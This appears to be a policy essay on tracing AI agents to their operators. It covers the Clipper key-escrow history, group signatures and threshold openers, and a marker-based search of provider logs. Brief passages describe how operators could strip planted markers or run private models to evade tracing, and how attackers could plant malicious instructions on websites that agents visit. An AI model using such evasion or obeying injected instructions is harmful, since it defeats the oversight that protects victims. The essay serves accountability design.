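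This evidence is limited because the interviews took place in 2021, more than 20 years after the events, and only 11 of the 55 people approached took part. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the majority and gave more weight to court rulings against the export rules and to public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, a former top lawyer at the NSA, agreed that industry was important but said nobody had examined the industry's claim closely. He suggested that a company could have escrowed Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts.

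Even so, later events fit the commercial explanation. The government relaxed the export rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) found that this appeared to satisfy industry, while privacy groups remained worried about surveillance. If privacy had been decisive, the government would probably have had to offer those groups more.

Free encryption software is a less convincing explanation for Clipper's failure. Crypto Museum attributes Clipper's early end to programs such as PGP, which anyone could download. But several people whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered PGP as too difficult for most users, and Denning thought it had no effect on the policy. PGP probably mattered mainly because it proved that export rules could not keep strong encryption inside the United States.

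None of the interviewees named Blaze's discovery as decisive, and the policy lasted three more years after it. Jarvis and Martin also do not include the lack of a legal remedy among the main causes they consider. This gap was a serious defect for anyone whose key an agent might misuse, but there is little sign that it changed the outcome.

### The argument since 1997

Abelson and colleagues, a group of 11 specialists that included Blaze, argued that key escrow was dangerous because of what governments wanted from it, whatever the design. Police wanted access to calls as well as stored files, within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. Someone would therefore have to keep extremely sensitive keys secure for years yet ready for immediate use. Splitting the keys or using private agents to hold them would not remove this conflict. The paper warned that a global system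 could cost many billions of dollars but did not estimate how likely a breach would be.

The same 11 people and four others, including Susan Landau, returned to the subject in 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*. By then, many services created a temporary key for each conversation and deleted it afterwards, so a thief who broke in later could not read old messages. To guarantee police access, services would have to keep those keys or something equivalent. The paper also raised the question of which governments should have access to a product that people use worldwide.

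Law enforcement officials, including William Barr as US Attorney General in 2019, have replied that no system is perfectly secure, so a small extra risk can be worth accepting to solve serious crimes. Other officials have looked for designs that do not need a store of keys. In the UK, some suggested that a messaging company could silently add a government user to a suspect's encrypted chat. Another proposal would have phones check images against a list of known child abuse material. Civil rights groups and companies objected that both methods would create new weaknesses and that governments could abuse them.

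The case for police access has become stronger in one respect, because encryption now hinders a substantial number of wiretaps. Blaze wrote in 2011 that police had encountered encryption in six of the previous year's 3,194 US wiretaps and that it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. In 2025, it kept officials from reading the messages in hundreds of wiretaps. That figure does not show how many investigations failed, because police can often find the same evidence on a suspect's phone or in a company's records.

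Later evidence also supported the case against built-in access. In October 2024, American newspapers reported that hackers linked to China had broken into several US phone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The next month, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information US police had requested under court orders, stolen customers' call records, and eavesdropped on some people in government and politics.

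The breach confirms that foreign intelligence services will attack systems built for lawful access. It does not prove that escrowed keys would have leaked, because the phone companies did not use key escrow and the hackers entered much more than the wiretap systems. The breach also matters for any desk that traces AI agents, because a spy who saw its list of open requests would learn which of their own operations investigators had noticed.

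The dispute has continued in the UK and the EU. Early in 2025, according to press reports, the UK secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that Apple itself could not decrypt. Apple withdrew the optional encryption from British customers and challenged the order. The US director of national intelligence said in August that the UK had agreed to drop its demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new one limited to British users. As with Clipper, customers abroad were a large part of the problem, but this time they were Americans whose data the UK wanted.

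EU governments argued for more than three years over a plan to make messaging services scan for child abuse material. Critics said the plan would undermine encryption. In November 2025, the governments settled on a version without compulsory scanning, which still needed the European Parliament's agreement in 2026. The European Commission also promised a technology roadmap for 2026 on giving police lawful access to encrypted data.

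### What a thief would gain

Clipper's escrow agents held keys to the content of people's calls. Tracing an AI agent requires only the link between its identifier and an account, and then the account holder's name. A thief who stole these links would learn which accounts the AI agents belonged to, but would not get keys to anyone's calls.

| | Stolen Clipper keys | Stolen identity links |
|---|---|---|
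| What else the thief needs | The family key and a recording of the encrypted calls | Any record in which the identifier appears |
| What the thief learns | Everything said on those calls | Who operated the agent |
| Future activity | Exposed until the owner replaces the chip | Protected once the operator gets a new identifier |
| Past activity | Exposed if someone recorded it | Exposed wherever a website kept its logs |

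Identity links reveal less about each person than Clipper keys do, but a thief could exploit them more easily. A thief with Clipper keys would also have to tap phone lines, while one with identity links could use the ordinary logs of any website the agents had visited. A government that stole the links, for example, could discover which of its citizens had used an agent to collect evidence of corruption.

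The links should also never be stored with the secret keys that agents use to sign their requests. Abelson and colleagues warned that there is no legitimate reason to keep spare copies of signing keys, because a user who loses one can get a new one. Anyone with a copy could forge the user's signature. If an escrow body held the retailer's signing key, a thief or a dishonest employee could attack the bicycle shop in the retailer's name, and the retailer could no longer prove its innocence.

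### What carries over to agents

Some of Clipper's difficulties arose because it was designed for wiretapping, which fails if the suspect knows about it. Users therefore could not be told when an escrow agent released their keys. Most incidents involving AI agents don't require such secrecy. The retailer would want to know that its agent had broken a shop's website, and an operator who learns of a mistaken disclosure can challenge it.

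Speed is also less important for tracing agents. Police needed the device key to understand anything they intercepted. A harmful agent can usually be stopped without knowing who is behind it, so the body that holds the names can take a day or two unless someone's life is in danger. With that extra time, it could keep its records offline and require several people to approve each release. Clipper's designers had to give up much of that protection to meet their two-hour goal.

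A criminal in 1994 could evade Clipper by buying a phone without it, and one today could evade an identity scheme for AI agents by running an open-weight model, which requires no account at an AI company. But Clipper was useful only against people with something to hide, who had the strongest reason to avoid it. Many agent incidents are accidents, and an operator who does not expect to cause harm has little reason to evade a scheme that is cheap and convenient.

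Foreign customers could object again. A French company might not want a US agency to hold a list of its agents, particularly if a rival provider offered the same service without such a list. Baker's suggestion of local custody could help, with a French body holding the links for French customers. But an incident in another country would then require two bodies to cooperate within hours, possibly at night. Whoever holds the links should also be liable for releasing them wrongly, a protection Clipper's users did not have.

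Clipper also gave investigators too much access at once. Even if they needed only one call, the escrow agents released a device key that could decrypt every call the device made. After that, any limit on access depended on the police erasing the key on time. A permanent identifier for an AI agent would have a similar defect. If a court revealed the operator's name over a single incident, anyone who learned it could link the operator to everything the agent had done under that identifier. A new identifier for each task would limit the exposure to that task, but the escrow body would then need a way to trace millions of short-lived identifiers without keeping a list that a thief could steal.

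## Identity escrow: revealing one name under conditions that mathematics enforces

An AI agent that uses a new identifier for every task is hard to track online, but after an incident somebody must be able to link one of those identifiers to the agent's operator. Cryptographers worked out in the 1990s how to do this without a master list of identifiers. Each message the agent signs carries its operator's encrypted identity, which only a designated "opener" can decrypt. Opening one signature reveals who made it and leaves the others anonymous.

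### Signing as "someone in the group"

*Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) introduced the basic tool for identity escrow. A member of a group signs a message, and anyone can confirm that some member signed it, but only a designated party, called the opener, can find out which one.

*Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) applied key escrow to identification. One party withholds its identity from another, but hands over information that is guaranteed to let an authorised third party work it out. After helping to set up a new user, the third party does nothing until somebody needs to know a user's identity, so it doesn't have to learn which websites that user visits.

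Suppose that the retailer with the price-checking agent joins a group of several thousand businesses that run agents. The system would work like this:

1. To join, the retailer creates a secret signing key and proves its legal identity to the group's manager. The manager certifies the matching public key but never sees the secret one.
2. To sign a request to the bicycle shop, the agent encrypts the retailer's public key so that only the opener can read it. It adds a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the encrypted identity belongs to a certified member, and that this member signed the request.
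3. To verify the signature, the shop's server checks the proof against the group's public key. The shop now knows that the opener could identify the sender.
4. To open the signature, the opener decrypts the identity inside it.
5. To prove that the opening is correct, the opener produces evidence that anyone can check. In the scheme that Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, describe, this evidence is a second signature, hidden inside the encrypted part, that only the retailer's secret key could have made.

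The last step prevents a dishonest opener from falsely attributing the retailer's request to somebody else. It also provides the binding that Clipper lacked, since nobody can attach another member's identity to their own message.

Kohlweiss and Miers point out that keeping the opener separate from the manager is useful. The manager has to stay online to admit members, while the opener works rarely and could keep its key offline. A thief who broke into the manager's systems would then be unable to open signatures.

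Ordinary group signatures are small enough for the shop to store one with every request. *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents one about the size of a standard RSA signature, a common kind that takes up a few hundred bytes. According to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026), group signatures are already used in applications such as remote attestation, where a computer proves that it is running approved software.

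The same paper describes "linkable" group signatures, which let a website recognise that two requests came from the same member. The website could use this to limit how often each member visits. But opening one linkable signature reveals who made all the signatures linked to it, which brings back part of the problem with permanent identifiers. A sensible compromise would be to make signatures linkable only within one website and one day.

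No signature scheme hides everything. The shop still sees the address of the retailer's rented computer, and a group with three members offers little anonymity.

### Dividing the opener's power

A single opener can open every signature that anyone in the group has made. Secret sharing reduces this risk by dividing the opener's key among n parties so that any t of them can use it together, while fewer than t learn nothing about it.

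For t = 2, the secret number is the height of a straight line at zero, and each party receives a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. For t = 3, the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The parties can decrypt a single identity without reassembling the key. Each party applies its share to the encrypted identity, and any t of these partial results are enough to read it. This would release only one name, whereas Clipper's two escrow agents supplied halves of a key that unlocked every call a device made.

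The choice of t and n affects both speed and safety. Suppose that each party answers an urgent request within an hour with probability 0.9 and is corrupt with probability 0.05, and that the parties are independent of each other. The probability that at least t of the n parties answer is

P = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>, summed from k = t to k = n

where p is 0.9 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parties from n. Setting p to 0.05 instead gives the probability that enough parties are corrupt to open a signature improperly.

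| Parties needed | Enough answer within the hour | Enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two of two | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| Two of three | 0.97 | 0.0073 |
| Three of five | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| Four of five | 0.92 | 0.00003 |

A three-of-five scheme fails to deliver within the hour about once in 120 requests, compared with about once in five for a two-of-two scheme, and its risk of improper opening is less than half as large. It is also less vulnerable to a corrupt party who refuses to answer in order to protect a friend. However, five organisations must have staff on call at night, and all five see each request.

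These figures assume that the parties fail independently. All five might run the same software with the same flaw, rent servers from the same cloud company, close for the same public holiday or receive the same secret government order. If there is a 1% chance that a single event corrupts every party at once, the risk of improper opening rises to about 0.011 for three of five and 0.012 for two of two, so the larger group is hardly any safer. A 5% chance that something makes all five unreachable would cut the probability of an answer within the hour from 0.991 to 0.94. Choosing parties with different software, employers and governments therefore matters more than adding a sixth or seventh.

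### Making each opening visible

Secret sharing does not reveal whether three parties have agreed to open signatures for a friend or whether they approve every request they receive. Cryptographers have proposed several ways to expose such abuse, mostly for wiretaps and court orders.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public log for sealed US court orders, which companies are often forbidden to mention to the people concerned. For each order, a judge publishes a "commitment", which is a scrambled digest of the order's text and a long random number. The digest reveals nothing about the order. When secrecy ends, the judge can publish the text and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same digest, so the judge cannot substitute a different order.

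The judge posts the commitment and the date the seal expires. The police post a commitment to their data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public can see that the police made a request and that an order covered it, but not the target or the data. If linking the request to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can prove that it matches one of the last 1,000 orders without showing which.

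In tests on one 16-core computer, the proofs took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create and at most about a third of a second to check. Frankle and colleagues also tested a method for 12 appeals courts to add up figures from 1,000 judges without seeing any individual judge's numbers. This took less than 20 seconds. These delays would be acceptable for tracing an agent within hours.

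Companies could also use the log to detect some forgeries. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to eavesdrop on a love interest for about a year. A forged order has no matching commitment from a judge, so a company that checked the log would have good reason to refuse it.

But the design assumes that judges post every order. It also can't detect a police force and a company that collude and post nothing. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who should ask for the log entries before admitting the evidence. That check is little help if the investigation never reaches trial.

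In emergencies, the openers could post a commitment to each request before they act, and the court could post its decision within the legal deadline. Anyone could then count the requests still undecided after 48 hours.

#### Proving who was not traced

Kohlweiss and Miers designed a scheme to let people check afterwards whether an authority had been able to trace them. The authority gives each member a new encryption key every period, such as a month, and the member's signatures carry their identity encrypted with that key. The authority secretly chooses whether the key is a version of its own, which lets it read the identity, or a version of one that nobody can use for decryption, which keeps the member anonymous.

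A public key is a pair of numbers (A, B), where B = A<sup>γ</sup> and γ is the secret needed for decryption. The calculations use a number system where finding γ from A and B is infeasible.

- To disguise the key, the authority raises both numbers to the same random power r, giving (A<sup>r</sup>, B<sup>r</sup>). The secret γ still works.
- To encrypt an identity m with a key (A, B), the member picks a random number s and computes (A<sup>s</sup>, B<sup>s</sup> × m).
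- To decrypt it, the authority raises A<sup>s</sup> to the power γ, which gives B<sup>s</sup>, and divides.

A member who receives a disguised key cannot tell which original key it came from, so a suspect doesn't find out about an investigation. The authority later reveals r, which lets anyone check the original key, so it cannot trace someone and then prove that it didn't. Kohlweiss and Miers also suggest publishing all the disguised keys, so the authority could prove that it was tracing fewer than, say, 1% of members without naming them.

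The paper proves that untraced members stay anonymous even if a corrupt authority controls the rest of the system, and that nobody can forge a member's signature. The proofs assume that the underlying encryption and signatures are secure and that nobody knows the secret for the unusable key. Somebody must also make the authority eventually reveal r, and any abuse will already have happened by then. The signatures would be 11 to 45 kilobytes long, many times the size of ordinary group signatures, and the paper describes the scheme as "mostly of theoretical interest".

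The scheme also suits wiretaps better than agent incidents. The authority has to choose whom to trace before that person signs anything, but the bicycle shop starts with a signature and doesn't know who made it. An extension of the scheme can recover a suspect's past signatures the next time that person renews their key. But the authority might have to recover every member's key to find an unknown signer, and a criminal with a disposable account would never renew theirs.

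#### Publication as a condition of access

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes a system designed to make it impossible to decrypt a message without leaving a public trace. Before the police can use a warrant, they must "activate" it, which publishes some information about the warrant and a proof that it complies with a public policy. The policy might limit the number of targets or the types of data, and the people who write it decide how much about the warrant to reveal. The messages stay secret from the public.

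The result depends on whether the warrant comes before or after the message. If the warrant comes first, the sender's software can attach a second encrypted copy that the police can read only if an active warrant covers the message. Green and colleagues showed how to build this with existing cryptographic methods and proved that it works as intended even if the police and the judge are both corrupt, as long as the initial setup and the public log are trustworthy.

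If the warrant comes after the message is sent, the message must already be encrypted so that only proof of publication can unlock it. This requires a kind of encryption that probably does not exist in a general form. Green and colleagues proved that any system meeting their definition for past messages would have to contain a version of this encryption, and they concluded that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. They did not measure a running system and stressed that they were not proposing one for real use.

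This result is discouraging for attribution, because tracing an agent after an incident means decrypting an identity that the agent encrypted before anyone suspected it. The practical alternative is a permanent key divided among several openers. Each opener could refuse to use its share until the request appears in a public log, but the cryptography would not enforce that rule. In a three-of-five system, any three openers who collude can open signatures without logging a request.

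### Escrowed identities for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents use related cryptography to limit what websites learn. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) builds on digital credentials that let a holder prove, for example, that an approved institution has checked their identity, without revealing personal details. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses a similar method to let an agent prove that its certificate is valid and covers a particular capability while hiding the rest. The extra privacy makes each check slower than with a basic certificate. These credentials would protect the retailer's privacy, but the shop could use one to reach the retailer after an incident only if it also had an opener.

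The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe does allow an agent to be traced to its operator, but it splits the information needed between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's face and identity once. It then sends a reference number, without the name, to the State Information Center, part of the country's economic planning agency. The center links the number to the public key of each agent the person registers. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, it proves that it has a verified owner, and the service records the call.

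To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders the center to provide the reference number, then orders the ministry to provide the name behind it. A thief or dishonest employee at either body would have only half of the link. Websites never hold the name, so neither a data breach nor a court order can get it from them.

The split is organisational, so no cryptography stops an improper trace if both bodies cooperate. He and colleagues admit that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better. They chose two bodies because the national identity service already worked that way, and they warn that a threshold scheme might fail if too few parties were available. Their own system is at least as vulnerable to that problem, since it needs both bodies every time. With the probabilities used above, it would produce a name within the hour at most 81% of the time, and probably less often because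 the second order has to wait for the first.

The design has other privacy weaknesses. Each agent has a permanent public identifier, so websites can pool their records and follow it. Unlinkable group signatures would prevent this. The center can also see that several agents belong to one person, without knowing who that is. Each body can log its own half of a trace, but no auditor can currently combine the logs to check the whole trace. The system does not notify people when it helps to reveal their identity.

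He and his colleagues wrote before the public launch they planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements of speed, cost or use. They promise to publish the number of traces if government rules allow, and say they will not treat a low number as proof of success.

The center can cancel a person's credentials without knowing their name, a feature that would be useful elsewhere. Services that check credentials will then reject that person's agents from the next call. This could stop a harmful agent quickly, but it would also let officials shut down somebody's agents by mistake or for political reasons. At present the center may act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, but the paper doesn't specify which agencies qualify or how a person could appeal.

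### What the mathematics cannot settle

A valid signature proves that a member's agent sent a request, but not that the request did any harm. Suppose one of the retailer's competitors wants to know who has been checking its own prices. It could take the signature from an ordinary visit, falsely report an attack and ask for the name. The signature would be genuine and the opening provably correct.

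The openers therefore have to examine the evidence, such as traffic records from the web host. If all five rely on the same police summary, their five approvals amount to one judgement, and the calculation above no longer holds. A fixed limit on openings per day would prevent mass abuse, but it would not stop a single false claim and could block legitimate openings during a large attack.

Governments can also compel openers. He and colleagues say that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both bodies, and that a cryptographic threshold has the same weakness if all the parties are in one country. Spreading the openers across several countries would prevent any single government from forcing an opening, and different time zones would make it easier to find someone awake. But each opener would need a legal basis for answering a foreign request. He and colleagues argue that countries with strong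 courts should apply their own legal standards to trace requests from countries without them, and refuse requests that don't meet those standards. They predict that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries.

Some people cannot safely trust anyone with the power to reveal their name. Ring signatures let them sign as one of a set of people without a manager, and nobody can open the signature to identify them. According to the paper on sponsored group signatures, this is essential for whistleblowers. A website that accepted only openable signatures would shut these people out, but if it also accepted ring signatures, criminals could use them to stay anonymous too.

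Even a correct opening may identify the wrong person. A thief can steal a signing key, and a criminal can pay someone else to register. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened with other real-name systems. Because the Chinese system checks each person only once, a single recruit could register any number of agents. Agents started by another agent can also share its key, and then the signature does not show which of them acted.

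The proof of correct opening could make such mistakes worse, because a court might treat it as proof of guilt when it shows only whose key signed. Certificates that expire after a few days would limit the use of a stolen key, but the AI provider would still need to check its session log.

Finally, identity escrow covers only agents that sign. The bicycle shop could serve signed agents faster, but it could not turn away every unsigned visitor without losing its human customers, and an attacker could pose as one of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited security flaws, so requiring visitors to sign would not have made them identify themselves.

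## Searching a provider's logs for one agent, without identifiers for all

An agent that signs nothing can still leave a trace with the company that hosts its model, because the model has to receive what the agent reads. If the bicycle shop shows the retailer's agent an unusual product code, that code will probably soon appear in the provider's session log, alongside the retailer's account. Chocron and colleagues built a protocol on this idea. It doesn't require agents to have identifiers, or operators to register or disclose anything in advance.

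A victim could then create on purpose the kind of clue that Hugging Face and OpenAI shared only by accident.

### How the search works

An authorised party runs the search for the victim, so that providers don't have to deal with every complaint from the public. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. Suppose that the bicycle shop's web host has this role:

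1. The shop reports the flood of requests. The host works out what the agent reads and adds a marker, such as an invented product code, to the page it serves to the agent's address.
2. The agent fetches the page, and the host records the time.
3. The host sends the marker to the provider, along with a short period around that time. The period allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
4. The provider searches the sessions that were active in that period and ranks those that match.
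5. After reviewing the matches, the provider can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also return the result to the host or preserve it for the police.

The short period keeps the search manageable because the work depends on how many sessions were active then, not on the size of the whole log.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
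| Web host | When the agent read the marker, and any result the provider returns | The content of unrelated sessions |
| Provider | The marker, the period and the matching sessions | What the agent did at the shop, beyond what the host reports |
| Shop | Whatever the host passes on | Whose account it was, unless somebody discloses it |
| Retailer | Nothing until the provider acts | That a search is under way |

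Nobody outside the provider has to learn the retailer's name. To guard against false complaints, Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider authenticates each request, requires a legitimate reason, limits the number of requests and records them for audit.

Planting the marker is easy if the agent answers messages or phone calls, because the authorised party can contact it. Otherwise, the marker has to be somewhere the agent will go next. The retailer's agent returns to the same pages every night, but an intruder who picks new targets is much harder to predict. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it does not incriminate anyone. In the shop's case, the host also has to serve a page that loads, because the retailer's harness may retry failed requests without passing the failures on to the model.

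### Exact markers and markers of meaning

The simplest marker is an exact string, such as a reference number or a filename. A code of six random letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so an unrelated session is very unlikely to contain it by chance. In the experiments, the search found every planted code that reached the model.

Some codes never reach the provider's logs because an agent may discard the hidden parts of a web page, summarise the rest, or mishear a reference number on the phone. Codes in visible text did fairly well, and the best survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model first extracted each page's content.

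An operator can remove an exact code by rewriting incoming text, so Chocron and colleagues also developed markers of meaning, which are properties of the content such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a web page. These markers usually survive rewording, but each is common by itself. For example, thousands of customers may be angry at once.

The authorised party therefore uses a combination. It draws *k* properties at random from a longer list, keeps the draw secret from the operator, and works them into what the agent reads. Software at the provider then estimates which properties each session contains. If K is the set of properties drawn and F is the set that the software finds, a session matches when

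|F ∩ K| ≥ m

This means at least *m* of the *k* properties are present. The conversation experiment used a list of 30 properties, which allows 142,506 different draws of five.

Raising *m* reduces false matches but makes it easier to miss the right session. If each property appeared independently in one innocent session out of ten, about 0.9% of innocent sessions would contain at least three of the five, and 0.05% would contain at least four. Real properties often occur together, so the false-match rate has to be measured. Chocron and colleagues checked how often each candidate appeared in 500 ordinary items and discarded the rarest and the most common.

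### Results in three kinds of task

The first experiment used 200,000 twelve-turn conversations written by a language model. A model added markers by rewriting one of the user's turns for each property. The second experiment put markers into 10,000 real web pages. In the third, an agent tried to break into 15 practice websites.

With five properties in each draw, the search found nearly all the marked sessions in every task. The false-match rates differed far more.

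| Task | Properties that had to match | Marked sessions found | False matches | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Security | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The web result would be of little use to the bicycle shop because more than one in ten unmarked pages matched. Requiring all five properties reduced false matches to 2.0%, but the search then found only 86.3% of the marked pages.

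The conversation result is the most solid of the three, though real conversations are probably more varied than artificial ones. The security test had only 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means the search missed one. One more false match would have raised that test's false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. In both the web and security tests, the marked items were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Chocron and colleagues did not test the method on a provider's real logs.

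Operators who alter incoming text can also lower the detection rate for markers based on the text's meaning. But the properties that serve as these markers carry information the agent needs, so removing them tends to make the agent worse at its work. The retailer has no reason to try this, though a criminal might accept a less effective agent.

### How many matches would be innocent

Suppose that a provider has 10,000 active conversations in the search period and that one of them is the source. With a false-match rate of 1.5%, about 150 innocent conversations will match. The right one is probably on the list too, but the chance that any particular match is the source is only about

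0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6%

A stricter setting drew nine properties and required six to match. It reduced false matches to 0.20%, or 20 out of 10,000 conversations, but found only 79% of the marked ones. Each match would have about a 4% chance of being the source, and in about one search in five the source would not be on the list.

If the authorised party can reach the agent twice, it could repeat the search with a new draw and keep only the conversations that match both times. Chocron and colleagues did not test this, but the possible gain is easy to calculate if errors in the two rounds are independent.

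| Search of 10,000 conversations | Innocent matches | Chance of finding the source | Chance that a given match is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, three of five | 150 | 96% | 0.6% |
| One round, six of nine | 20 | 79% | 4% |
| Two rounds, three of five each time | 2 | 93% | 29% |

The errors would not be fully independent, because a customer with an unusual way of writing might match both times. But many innocent conversations would have ended before the second round, so two rounds should help considerably, even if the last row is optimistic.

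False matches also slow the response. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, checking 150 takes more than 12 hours, while checking 20 takes less than two. A provider could therefore miss a deadline of a few hours even if the software finishes quickly.

### Review, a temporary hold, or a name

A list of 150 conversations, nearly all of them innocent, can justify only a review. A review still intrudes on privacy, because staff may read conversations unrelated to the incident. Staff should first compare the matches with other evidence, such as the source address in the victim's records, and open only the few that still fit. Chocron and colleagues also want providers to review matches before acting, and to choose a threshold that suits the consequences of a mistake.

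A temporary hold requires stronger evidence. Suspending all 20 accounts on the stricter list would interrupt at least 19 innocent customers and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the agent. That might be defensible for a few minutes if the agent was disabling a hospital's systems, but not if it was slowing down a bicycle shop's.

An exact marker can provide that evidence. If the host shows a random code only to the address that is flooding the shop, and the code then appears in a single session, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it proves only that the session received the code. If the host had shown the code to every visitor, shopping assistants and other price-checking agents would match too. Staff should therefore check that the session's activity fits the complaint before suspending the account.

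Naming the account holder requires more than a high position in a ranked list of sessions, because the disclosure can't be undone. The provider would need a single matching session, confirmed by other records, and a legal basis for the disclosure.

US courts have considered a similar kind of search. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google search its location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building. In stages, Google gave police more detail about fewer users, ending with three names. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that in June the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left open whether the warrant was valid. Two justices would have ruled the search unconstitutional because no judge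 supervised how the users were narrowed down and Google and the police had too much discretion.

NC Criminal Law suggests that the ruling may also affect other searches of large databases for an unknown suspect, such as demands for the names of people who entered particular search terms. A police demand to know whose session contained a marker would be similar. It would be narrower in one respect, because investigators would already know the text and roughly when the agent read it, but software would still have to scan thousands of private sessions. A provider that searches its own logs and suspends an account, without giving the police anything, avoids much of this difficulty.

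### What has to be in place

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps searchable records of inputs, outputs, times and accounts for a limited period, but a zero-retention arrangement may rule this out. Scanning live traffic might avoid the problem, because the host decides when to plant the marker. The host could send the marker to the provider first, and software could look for it as text passed through, without storing anything. This would mean inspecting everyone's traffic, but only for a few minutes and for a single string.

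A host that doesn't know which provider to ask must ask all of them. This does little harm to privacy if the host has an exact marker, because the wrong providers should find nothing. Markers of meaning are much less suitable for such a broad search. If five providers each had 10,000 active conversations, the stricter setting would produce about 100 innocent matches. Only one provider would have the source, so reviewers at the other four would be reading private conversations with no chance of finding it.

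Finally, a new marker can be planted only while the agent is still active and within reach. Once the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped on 13 July, nobody could have planted one for them. But text that the agent has already read can also serve as an exact marker if it is long and unusual enough. Hugging Face could have sent providers a few distinctive filenames or lines from its internal data, and OpenAI could have searched for them if it still had the logs.

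Websites can easily prepare for such a search by showing each visitor a unique reference number after a submission, as many online forms already do. An agent will often pass that number to its model. If the Philadelphia police site had done this and the police had become suspicious of the false murder tip, they could have asked AI providers to search their logs for the number, without any human visitor having to give up privacy.

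### Identifiers that agents carry all the time

With a permanent identifier, the victim would not have to reach the agent again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent ID, which identifies one running copy of an agent, from identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. As in identity escrow, a trusted intermediary could keep the binding private until somebody needs it.

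Identifiers would make tracing faster. The bicycle shop would find the agent's identifier in its own records at 3 a.m. and send it to the issuer, who could look up the account immediately. Nobody would have to review a list of innocent matches, although a stolen identifier could still point to the wrong operator.

Identifiers would also work across companies. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID could link incidents on several platforms to one agent, and "sub-agents" to the agent that created them. A login token works for only one service, and an internet address can change or belong to many users. A marker search finds only the sessions that received the marker, so a task that used models from three companies might require three searches.

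The disadvantage, as with the permanent identifiers in the Chinese system, is that websites could pool their records and follow an agent even when there is no emergency. Chan and colleagues add that leaked records could show attackers which agents are valuable targets and which websites they use. Attackers could then hide malicious instructions on those websites. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity can discourage people from whistleblowing or voicing unconventional opinions, and conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents.

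The marker search isn't clearly better for privacy than identifiers, though. It reveals nothing to websites about an agent's operator, but it requires the provider to keep what everyone's agents read. A law firm might accept an identifier for its agent if the provider deleted its prompts at once, since the prompts contain clients' secrets and the websites the agent visits reveal little. A journalist whose agent is investigating a company might rather have the provider keep the prompts than let the company's website see an identifier.

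Arbel and colleagues want to go further than an identifier. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. Its agents would need a digital certificate for every legally valid action, such as signing a contract or spending the company's money, which would give commercial agents a strong reason to carry one. But a flood of requests can damage a website without being legally valid, so the certificate would do less to expose agents that attack websites than agents that break contracts.

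### Adoption so far

Identifiers are spreading faster inside companies than on the open web. He et al. describe "no anonymous agents" as the baseline for commercial identity products, which register each agent, tie it to a human or organisational sponsor and make its activity auditable. Websites receive much less of this information. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that most of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index do not tell outsiders by default that they are AI. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, browser agents often ignore the file that sets out what automated visitors may do on a website. Their developers argue that the agents act for human users.

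An identifier for the platform behind an agent may be easier to adopt than one for each agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", whose requests carry a cryptographic signature from the platform that runs the agent or its browser. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks the signature. In principle, the signature only has to identify the platform, so the bicycle shop would know whom to contact without learning that the visitor was the retailer. For agents that sign, this would solve the problem that held up Hugging Face for a week. It also exposes less than a permanent identifier for each agent. However, the platform may not be the company that hosts the model, in which case the search would need another step.

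Common rules are still at an early stage. *AI Identity*, a review from April 2026, found no technical standard that covers the whole life of an agent's delegated authority, and no US federal law on AI identity. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents this year. The Cyberspace Administration of China has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Such a registry could help a victim find the developer, but someone else often operates the agent.

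### Agents that run on their operator's own model

A marker search cannot find an agent whose operator runs the model privately, because no outside company has a session log. This gap matters less for ordinary products, because most of the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which the model developers host. A search can also cover open-weight models if the operator rents access to them from a hosting company that keeps logs.

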